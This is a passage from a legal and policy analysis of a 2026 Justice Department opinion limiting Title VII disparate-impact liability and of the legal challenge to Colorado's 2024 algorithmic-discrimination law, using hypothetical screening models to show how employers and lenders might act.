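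A presumption that most hiring tests are job-related is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court stopped a power company from requiring a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The presumption also fits badly with the word "demonstrate" in Title VII. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court put the burden of persuasion on workers. Congress moved it back to employers in 1991, and the presumption undoes much of that change.

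Next, the worker must identify a particular practice and prove that it caused the gap, rather than outside conditions or the employer's other practices. This limit has the firmest basis, because Congress left that part of *Wards Cove* in place. Comparing the employer's model with an alternative can provide some of the proof. If Models A and B score the same people and A's gap is twice as large as B's, differences among the applicants cannot explain why A's is larger.

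Finally, the worker must prove that an alternative practice would have less disparate impact and serve the employer equally well, taking into account its cost and other burdens. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer may keep its current practice. The office borrows part of this test from *Callais*, which requires challengers' maps to meet a state's goals "just as well" as the state's own map.

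The office cites *Wards Cove* again for the rule about cost. But in the 1991 act, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The office also cites a 1988 opinion that treated cost the same way, but only a plurality of the Justices joined that part of it.

### Why an employer would still compare models

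The office writes that when an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, a court may infer that the employer's stated reasons are a "pretext" for discrimination. A court could draw that inference about an employer that had both models and deployed A with no reason to prefer it. To protect itself, an employer would want to know whether anything like Model B existed, and it could find out only by comparing racial effects. But if it then switched to B to narrow the gap, it would be altering racial balance on purpose, so an employer that has compared the models is at risk whichever one it picks.

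The safest defense is a reason unrelated to race, such as B's lower running costs. The office did not distinguish an employer that drops a useless barrier from one that aims for a racial ratio, though it could have. It described the steps employers take to avoid liability as "race-conscious—and thus racially discriminatory", assuming that every race-conscious choice is discrimination, which is the point in dispute.

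Like *Callais*, the opinion also gives employers some reason not to build alternatives, since an employer without any has refused nothing.

The office's limits also conflict with one another. The office states in its summary that only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. A model that is right about four applicants in five easily passes that test, so a court would never consider Model B. But Title VII's third step exists for job-related practices, as the office explains in its history of the law, and its discussion of pretext makes sense only if that step still has some effect.

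Assuming it does, an equally accurate alternative is in a much better position than a costlier one. Model C, from the earlier example, makes ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than A or B:

| Alternative to Model A | If the employer refuses it | If the employer adopts it for its smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model B, equally accurate | A court may infer pretext, because nothing else explains the refusal | Race was a reason, but the employer gave up no accuracy |
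| Model C, less accurate | The extra mistakes explain the refusal | Race was a reason, and the employer accepted worse hires |

The office reasons that a business that rejects a less effective or more expensive practice probably does so because of its effectiveness or expense. Upstart's Model 2, which had a slightly worse error score, would fail under this standard if an employer used it, because the dispute between Upstart and its monitor shows that the model's effectiveness was debatable. The same reasoning hurts an employer that adopts the more expensive model, because paying more for a smaller gap is evidence of how much the gap mattered to the employer. The office's rule about racial balance still applies to Model B even if it is as accurate as Model A, but equal accuracy lets the employer argue that Model A's larger gap served no business purpose.

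### What the cited cases decided

One of the two authorities the office cites for its sentence about racial balance is *Callais*, which it quotes as saying that strict scrutiny applies if race "played a role in a decision made by a government actor". The office adds in its own words that this includes decisions made "at the behest of" the government, and that race discrimination has occurred when race plays such a role. *Callais* concerned a government, Louisiana, that used race to draw district lines. A private employer choosing between two neutral models is not a government and is not using race in that way.

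The other authority is Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case about Thomas Jefferson High School. That dissent sets no precedent, and the office does not discuss the Fourth Circuit decision that Alito was criticizing. Banks and colleagues fear that the Court is moving toward Alito's view, but even they write that the Court has not held that a goal of racial integration is a discriminatory purpose. The Maryland schools case now before the Justices could bring them closer to addressing that question.

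The office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* for its premise. Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers evaluate racial outcomes and act because of them. He foresaw a "war" between disparate impact and equal protection. But he wrote only for himself, and he raised but did not answer the constitutional question, which the majority had expressly left open.

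Scalia also mentioned the theory that the office adopts, that disparate impact might survive as an "evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" deliberate discrimination. But he doubted that Title VII fits that description, because it gives no defense to employers who act in good faith. *Griggs* supports his doubt. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court held that good intent did not make the company's requirements lawful. The office answers that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts cast doubt on the lower courts' finding, but the Court's rule did not depend on rejecting it.

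*Inclusive Communities* supports the office's position more strongly. A Dallas nonprofit had sued a Texas agency, arguing that it approved tax credits for too many low-income housing projects in Black inner-city neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. But Justice Kennedy warned that "serious constitutional questions" might arise if a statistical gap were enough for liability, and that defendants might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. He therefore required "robust causality" and gave defendants leeway to explain their policies.

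The office describes these safeguards as the outer limits of what the Constitution permits. Kennedy wrote only that constitutional questions might arise, without deciding them. He was also interpreting a statute that, unlike Title VII, does not expressly require defendants to prove business necessity. And he valued disparate impact partly because it reaches unconscious prejudice, so he did not reduce it to a test for intent.

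*Callais* is a weaker basis for rewriting employment law. The Court narrowed Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act partly because that statute enforces the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional discrimination. Title VII's rules for private employers rest on Congress's power over interstate commerce, which is not limited to addressing intentional discrimination. The office therefore needs its separate argument that disparate-impact law compels employers to discriminate.

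The opinion also edits a quotation to make it look closer to employment law. In an unsigned June 2 order in the Alabama voting case, the Court referred to the tension between vote-dilution claims under the Voting Rights Act and "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues say this was the first time a majority used that phrase with approval. The opinion quotes the sentence but replaces the references to vote dilution and the Voting Rights Act with "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" in brackets. The brackets disclose the change, but the Court has not made that statement about employment.

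In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that majority-group workers need no more proof than other workers to claim disparate treatment. The office thinks the same rule applies to disparate-impact claims. That inference is easier to accept, because *Griggs* condemned preferences for any group, "minority or majority". Such a claim would not help a white applicant rejected under Model B, since white applicants would still have the higher selection rate.

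### Replies to the opinion

The best reply comes from *Inclusive Communities*. The office quotes its warning about racial targets and quotas but leaves out what Kennedy wrote soon after. He said that housing authorities may use "race-neutral tools" to foster diversity and combat racial isolation, and that "mere awareness of race" does not doom such an effort. He also wrote that when courts do more than strike down a practice, they should try to eliminate racial disparities by race-neutral means. So a majority of the Supreme Court approved of neutral measures with a racial aim, which the office's sentence about racial balance would rule out.

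The passage has limits as a precedent. No one in the case challenged a race-neutral diversity effort, so the Court did not need to approve one. Deciding where to build housing involves less direct competition than filling 500 jobs. Only two of the five Justices in the majority were still on the Court when it decided *Callais*.

*The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), an explainer by the National Women's Law Center (NWLC), raises a different objection. The office accuses the EEOC of imposing liability for unequal effects alone. NWLC replies that an employer is liable only if a specific policy causes the gap and either lacks a business justification or has a less harmful substitute. This correction is fair, because even the 1978 guidelines let an employer keep a validated test. But it does not fully answer the point about incentives, since an employer might drop a good test because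 validating it would cost more than replacing it.

NWLC also accuses the office of conflating disparate-impact law with affirmative action, which NWLC describes as taking race or gender into account in employment decisions for a limited time. The office does treat the two together when it rejects the EEOC's affirmative-action rules. Those rules let employers respond to disparate impact with racial goals and timetables, but also by adopting practices that eliminate the impact. Unlike a hiring goal that favors Black applicants, a change from Model A to Model B gives no weight to individuals' race. The office rejects the rules as a whole without considering that difference.

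In September, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, all Democrats, called disparate-impact liability a longstanding and constitutional tool. Their guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA (2026)). The attorneys general agree with Scalia that examining disparate effects can "smoke out" disguised discrimination, but they also want the law to cover unjustified barriers that nobody intended. They recommend collecting data to check that policies are fair, which is similar to the testing that concerns the office. They acknowledge in a footnote that their guidance creates no new legal duties, but they can enforce the state laws it describes.

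Banks and colleagues reject the office's view of equality but take its reasoning seriously as a forecast of how courts may rule. They distinguish between a model that produces racial disparities, a model that does so through proxies for race, and a person who selects among models to reduce the disparities. They think the Court's recent decisions put the third at legal risk, because only there does a human being consider race. On their account, someone who tries to fix a disparity therefore faces more legal risk than someone who never notices it.

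In their example, an employer's screening model selects white applicants far more often than Black applicants. The employer then either retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate one with a smaller gap. They write that a court could find either response discriminatory under *Ricci*, but concede that *Ricci* may be limited to its facts. The less accurate model resembles Model C, so the example doesn't cover the easier case of two equally accurate models.

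They also argue that if Congress's clear instruction in Section 2 could not justify race-conscious districts, vaguer disparate-impact laws may not justify race-conscious measures either. This argument applies more strongly to credit than to employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 but never expressly wrote it into ECOA.

### The opinion's force

Lawyers disagree about which agencies must follow the opinion. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. By long custom, agencies treat the office's advice as controlling within the executive branch.

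The opinion does not bind courts, change Title VII or stop workers and states from suing. NWLC warns that employers who follow it do so "at their own risk". NWLC points to a March 2026 case, *Rise Economy v. Vought*, in which a federal court in California rejected the office's interpretation of the law that funds the CFPB. The opinion's arguments may still influence judges. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect court challenges that use them.

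### Federal rules in December 2026

The Justice Department says the opinion helps carry out Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to Banks and colleagues, agencies must also reconsider pending cases and court-approved settlements that rely on the doctrine. They must explore whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws too. The federal campaign against such laws has since reached court in a suit over Colorado's AI law.

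On September 30, 2025, the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That month it also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

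The federal retreat has gone further in some fields than in others:

| Field | What federal agencies have done | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC has ended disparate-impact enforcement and proposed withdrawing its hiring guidelines | Title VII and workers' own suits |
| Credit | The CFPB's rule rejects disparate-impact claims under ECOA | Two suits against the rule, and state law |
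| Housing | The housing department (HUD) has proposed rescinding its rules | *Inclusive Communities* and private suits |
| Federal funding | The Justice and Education departments have rescinded their rules | Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination |

On June 12, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a second opinion, which Banks and colleagues cite, that ECOA creates no disparate-impact liability in credit. The CFPB had already adopted that position in April, so the opinion mainly adds the Justice Department's support.

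The change is most complete for federal funding. Since 2001, only agencies have been able to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, so when an agency rescinds its rule, no one else can take over enforcement.

HUD has also tried to influence how states enforce fair housing law. The National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026) reports that 15 states and the District of Columbia sued in March. They alleged that HUD was threatening to withhold money unless state agencies limited their enforcement of protections broader than the federal ones. Washington and other states have since won relief from those conditions, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Washington victorious over HUD's attack on fair housing protections*.

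Other states have strengthened their own laws. From January 1, 2027, Illinois will forbid employers to use criteria that have a discriminatory effect, even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026). New Jersey's rules cover automated hiring tools and can make a useful practice unlawful if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same objective, as JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* explains. DCI Consulting notes that some states have formally adopted the 1978 federal guidelines. Employers in those states may have to keep comparing selection rates by race even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines.

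### How employers responded on testing

Two weeks after the opinion, economists and lawyers who advise employers were telling them to keep measuring disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Dubravka Tosic, who analyzes statistics for discrimination cases, said that a company needs data to detect disparities and defend itself in court. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, warned against changing too much in either direction, because the next administration may return to the old enforcement priorities.

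Labor economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of pay, promotion and hiring practices in recent years. Tosic thought the opinion might encourage companies to use more tests and background checks. This evidence comes from a few advisers, some of whom sell audits, and the decline they describe began before June.

The federal government may also make disparities harder to find. In July it moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report their workforce demographics each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Tosic called the plan ironic because both workers and employers use such data in discrimination cases, including the suits by white men that Lucas has encouraged. Sama Agrawal, a labor economist at the consulting firm EmployStats, has seen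 employers become more interested over the past two years in analyses that combine race, gender and age, partly to learn which workplace practices may affect white men.

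## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

The Equal Protection Clause binds a state that orders lenders to reduce racial effects, though not a private lender that picks Model B on its own initiative. Colorado imposed such a duty on lenders in 2024, in what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the first comprehensive state AI statute. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in federal court. Colorado agreed not to enforce it and then passed a replacement without the duty.

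### What the 2024 law required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in, decisions about education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

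Developers and deployers (the firms that use a system to make decisions) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers what kinds of data they used in training, and how they tested for discrimination and reduced it. Deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess each system at least once a year and record what they did about any risks. A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

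If a firm met all these requirements, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. Only the attorney general could sue under the law. The law set no target ratio and did not mention less discriminatory alternatives, so it demanded less than the search that Black and colleagues propose. But it required deployers to check for discrimination every year, which made it harder for them to remain unaware of it. *Callais* and the Justice Department's opinion on hiring tests, by contrast, give firms some reason not to build alternatives.

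Whether the lender could have kept Model A depends on whether "unlawful" modifies impact as well as treatment. If it does, the law required care only against impacts that some other law forbids. A mortgage lender might then have had to switch to Model B, because refusing an equally good alternative can violate the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB no longer accepts disparate-impact claims under ECOA, so a car lender might have been able to keep Model A unless another state law covered its loans. If "unlawful" modifies only treatment, any racial gap could count as algorithmic discrimination. The first reading is more sensible, since almost every useful model affects some protected group differently.

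The definition excluded systems that a firm used solely to test itself for discrimination. That exclusion would cover building Models A and B and comparing their gaps. The definition also excluded systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The second exclusion became a main target of the lawsuit.

### xAI's free-speech case

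xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser on April 9, 2026. Its complaint raised six constitutional claims, focused mainly on free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). xAI argued that every method of reducing a model's bias, such as retraining it, changes the model's speech, so the law would force the company to express the state's views. PPC Land reports that xAI also called the diversity exemption viewpoint discrimination, because Colorado penalized only the disparities it disapproved of. The company added that the law was too vague and that it regulated business outside Colorado, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain.

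The speech argument applies better to Grok than to a loan model. Model A's score determines who gets a loan, and replacing it with Model B does not change anything the lender says. The law also exempted chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory content, unless someone used them for a decision such as whom to hire. It stated that it imposed no obligation that would adversely affect First Amendment rights, though that clause leaves firms to guess which duties still apply.

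### The claim that the duty compels discrimination

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case, on equal-protection grounds alone. Cooper and colleagues distinguish two claims in its complaint. The first is that the law "compels discrimination" because firms that fear liability for unintended impacts will distort their models' outputs. As Gibson (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *xAI v. Weiser*, disparities are inevitable, so firms will adjust their systems to remove them, until "demographic calibration" becomes the way to comply. In June the department made much the same argument about hiring tests.

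If Weiser had told the lender that reasonable care meant replacing Model A with Model B, the lender could have complied without using anyone's race in a score. It could not have set a lower cutoff for Black applicants instead, because the law also banned unlawful differential treatment, including of white applicants. That ban therefore steered firms toward race-neutral means. If "unlawful" also limits the ban on disparate impact, the lender would not have had to accept the less accurate Model C, since disparate-impact law lets a firm keep a model when no alternative serves its legitimate needs as well.

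When the Justice Department (2026) announced its intervention, one official, Brett Shumate, complained of laws that "force AI models to produce false results". That complaint does not apply to Model B, because it makes no more mistakes than Model A.

The claim becomes much stronger if choosing Model B for its smaller gap is racial discrimination, as the broad reading of the Harvard ruling implies. Colorado would then have been ordering private firms to do something it could not do itself. The vagueness of "reasonable care" also helps the department, because a lender might aim for equal selection rates just to avoid an investigation. The presumption in the firm's favor would have eased that pressure, since a firm earned it by following procedures rather than reaching a particular ratio.

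Even a completely successful challenge over race might not have ended the duty, because the law also covered traits such as age, disability and veteran status. The Constitution gives states far more freedom to treat people differently based on those traits.

### The claim that the exemption permits it

The department also claims that the law "authorizes discrimination" through its diversity exemption. The exemption would probably not have covered Model B. The lender uses B to predict repayment, so diversity is not the model's sole purpose. B also changes who the customers are without expanding their number, since the lender makes 500 loans with either model.

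A different plan fits the exemption better. Suppose the lender keeps Model A but uses a second model to review only the Black applicants rejected under A, and lends to 30 of them. The lender then makes 530 loans, and its selection rate for Black applicants rises to 42.5%, the same as under Model B. Every white applicant approved under Model A still gets a loan. But a white applicant rejected under Model A gets no second review, even with the same file as one of the 30, so the plan is a racial classification.

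| What the lender does | Duty of reasonable care | Diversity exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Compares Models A and B on past applicants | Helps to show care | Not needed, because self-testing has its own exemption |
| Replaces A with B | One way to comply | Probably does not apply |
| Reviews only refused Black applicants again | Violates the ban on unlawful treatment unless exempt | Could apply |

The duty therefore favors a change that would make at least 30 white applicants lose their loans, while the exemption could protect a change under which no white applicant loses a loan compared with Model A. The exemption is still more vulnerable to legal challenge, because courts are most suspicious of rules that treat individuals differently by race. The Harvard majority also rejected diversity as a reason for racial preferences. Colorado's other purpose, redressing "historical discrimination", is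 broader than the specific, identified discrimination that the majority said a government may remedy.

Colorado could reply that exempting conduct from one statute does not make it legal. The 2024 law preserved every claim available under other laws, so a white applicant denied a second review could still have sued under ECOA. A court could also read the exemption more narrowly, to cover only outreach, such as software that finds people to invite to apply. Such software expands the pool of applicants without deciding who gets a loan.

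The reply is good but incomplete. Weiser could have penalized a lender for a system that unlawfully disfavored Black applicants, while a lender that disfavored white applicants for the sake of diversity could have claimed the exemption. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a California measure that protected owners who refused for racial reasons to sell or rent their homes, because it encouraged private discrimination. That measure went much further than Colorado's, since it gave owners a right to refuse under the state constitution. But under *Reitman*, a state can violate the Equal Protection Clause by protecting private discrimination, even if the state itself doesn't discriminate.

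The two claims also lead to different remedies. A court that accepted only the challenge to the exemption could have struck it out and left the duty in place. Firms would then have had to avoid unlawful treatment of every group, with no exception for diversity, and could still have complied by using Model B. A court that accepted the challenge to the duty would have removed the law's central requirement.

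### Colorado's position

Colorado has not had to answer the equal-protection claims in court, because the parties agreed to suspend the case's deadlines on the day the department intervened. KUNC (2026) reports that the law's Democratic supporters had presented it as anti-discrimination guardrails for loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, describes the law in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) as regulating decisions about access to life's necessities. That purpose gives the state a reason to put the duty on firms, because they hold the data and a rejected applicant can rarely see how a system works.

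Governor Jared Polis signed the law with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, and Weiser and other prominent Democrats persuaded legislators to delay it. xAI quoted their remarks in its complaint, but their objections concerned the burden on business, not race, so they do little to support the department's claims.

Colorado's best constitutional support is the passage in *Inclusive Communities* that approves of race-neutral tools, but that passage does not help defend an exemption for racial preferences.

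### The pause and the replacement

The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, after a delay from February. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the joint request to pause it. His order shields firms from penalties and investigation for any alleged violation until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Cooper and colleagues report that Weiser had also agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decides that motion.

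Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes both provisions that the Justice Department attacked:

| | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessments | Yes | No |
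| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Human review after a refusal | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Firms remain liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and using an automated system is no defense. The replacement law allows such claims against both developers and deployers and divides fault between them, so a software company like Upstart and a bank that uses its model could each have to pay its share. A contract cannot shift that liability between them, except when a deployer uses a system in a way its developer never intended.

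The lender could therefore keep Model A without violating the new law, but it might still face a disparate-impact claim under another one. Switching to Model B might create evidence for a white applicant suing for disparate treatment. Deployers must keep records for three years to show that they have complied, and the law's examples of such records include change logs and documentation of "material mitigation changes".

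The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to decisions made from that date. The repeal of the 2024 law also takes effect that day, so on a literal reading the old duties have applied since June 30, although the court's order has left them without force. Morrison Foerster (2026) nevertheless concludes that the 2024 law will never take effect.

### The lawsuit in December 2026

The suit continued after the law changed. Under the April agreement, Weiser must finish writing rules before xAI files its motion, and xAI then has 28 days to file, according to the local news site Rocky Mountain Voice. Weiser published draft rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was still pending and enforcement still suspended on October 8. The new law requires final rules by January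 1, so the case was probably still waiting for them in early December. If Weiser issued them on January 1, xAI would have until January 29 to file.

No court is known to have ruled on the equal-protection question, and this case may never produce a ruling on it. From January, Colorado will have neither the duty nor the exemption, so the department's two claims will have nothing left to challenge. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the 2024 law. xAI has more reason to continue than the department does, because it objected to the old law's disclosure rules as compelled speech and could object to the new law's required notices on similar grounds.
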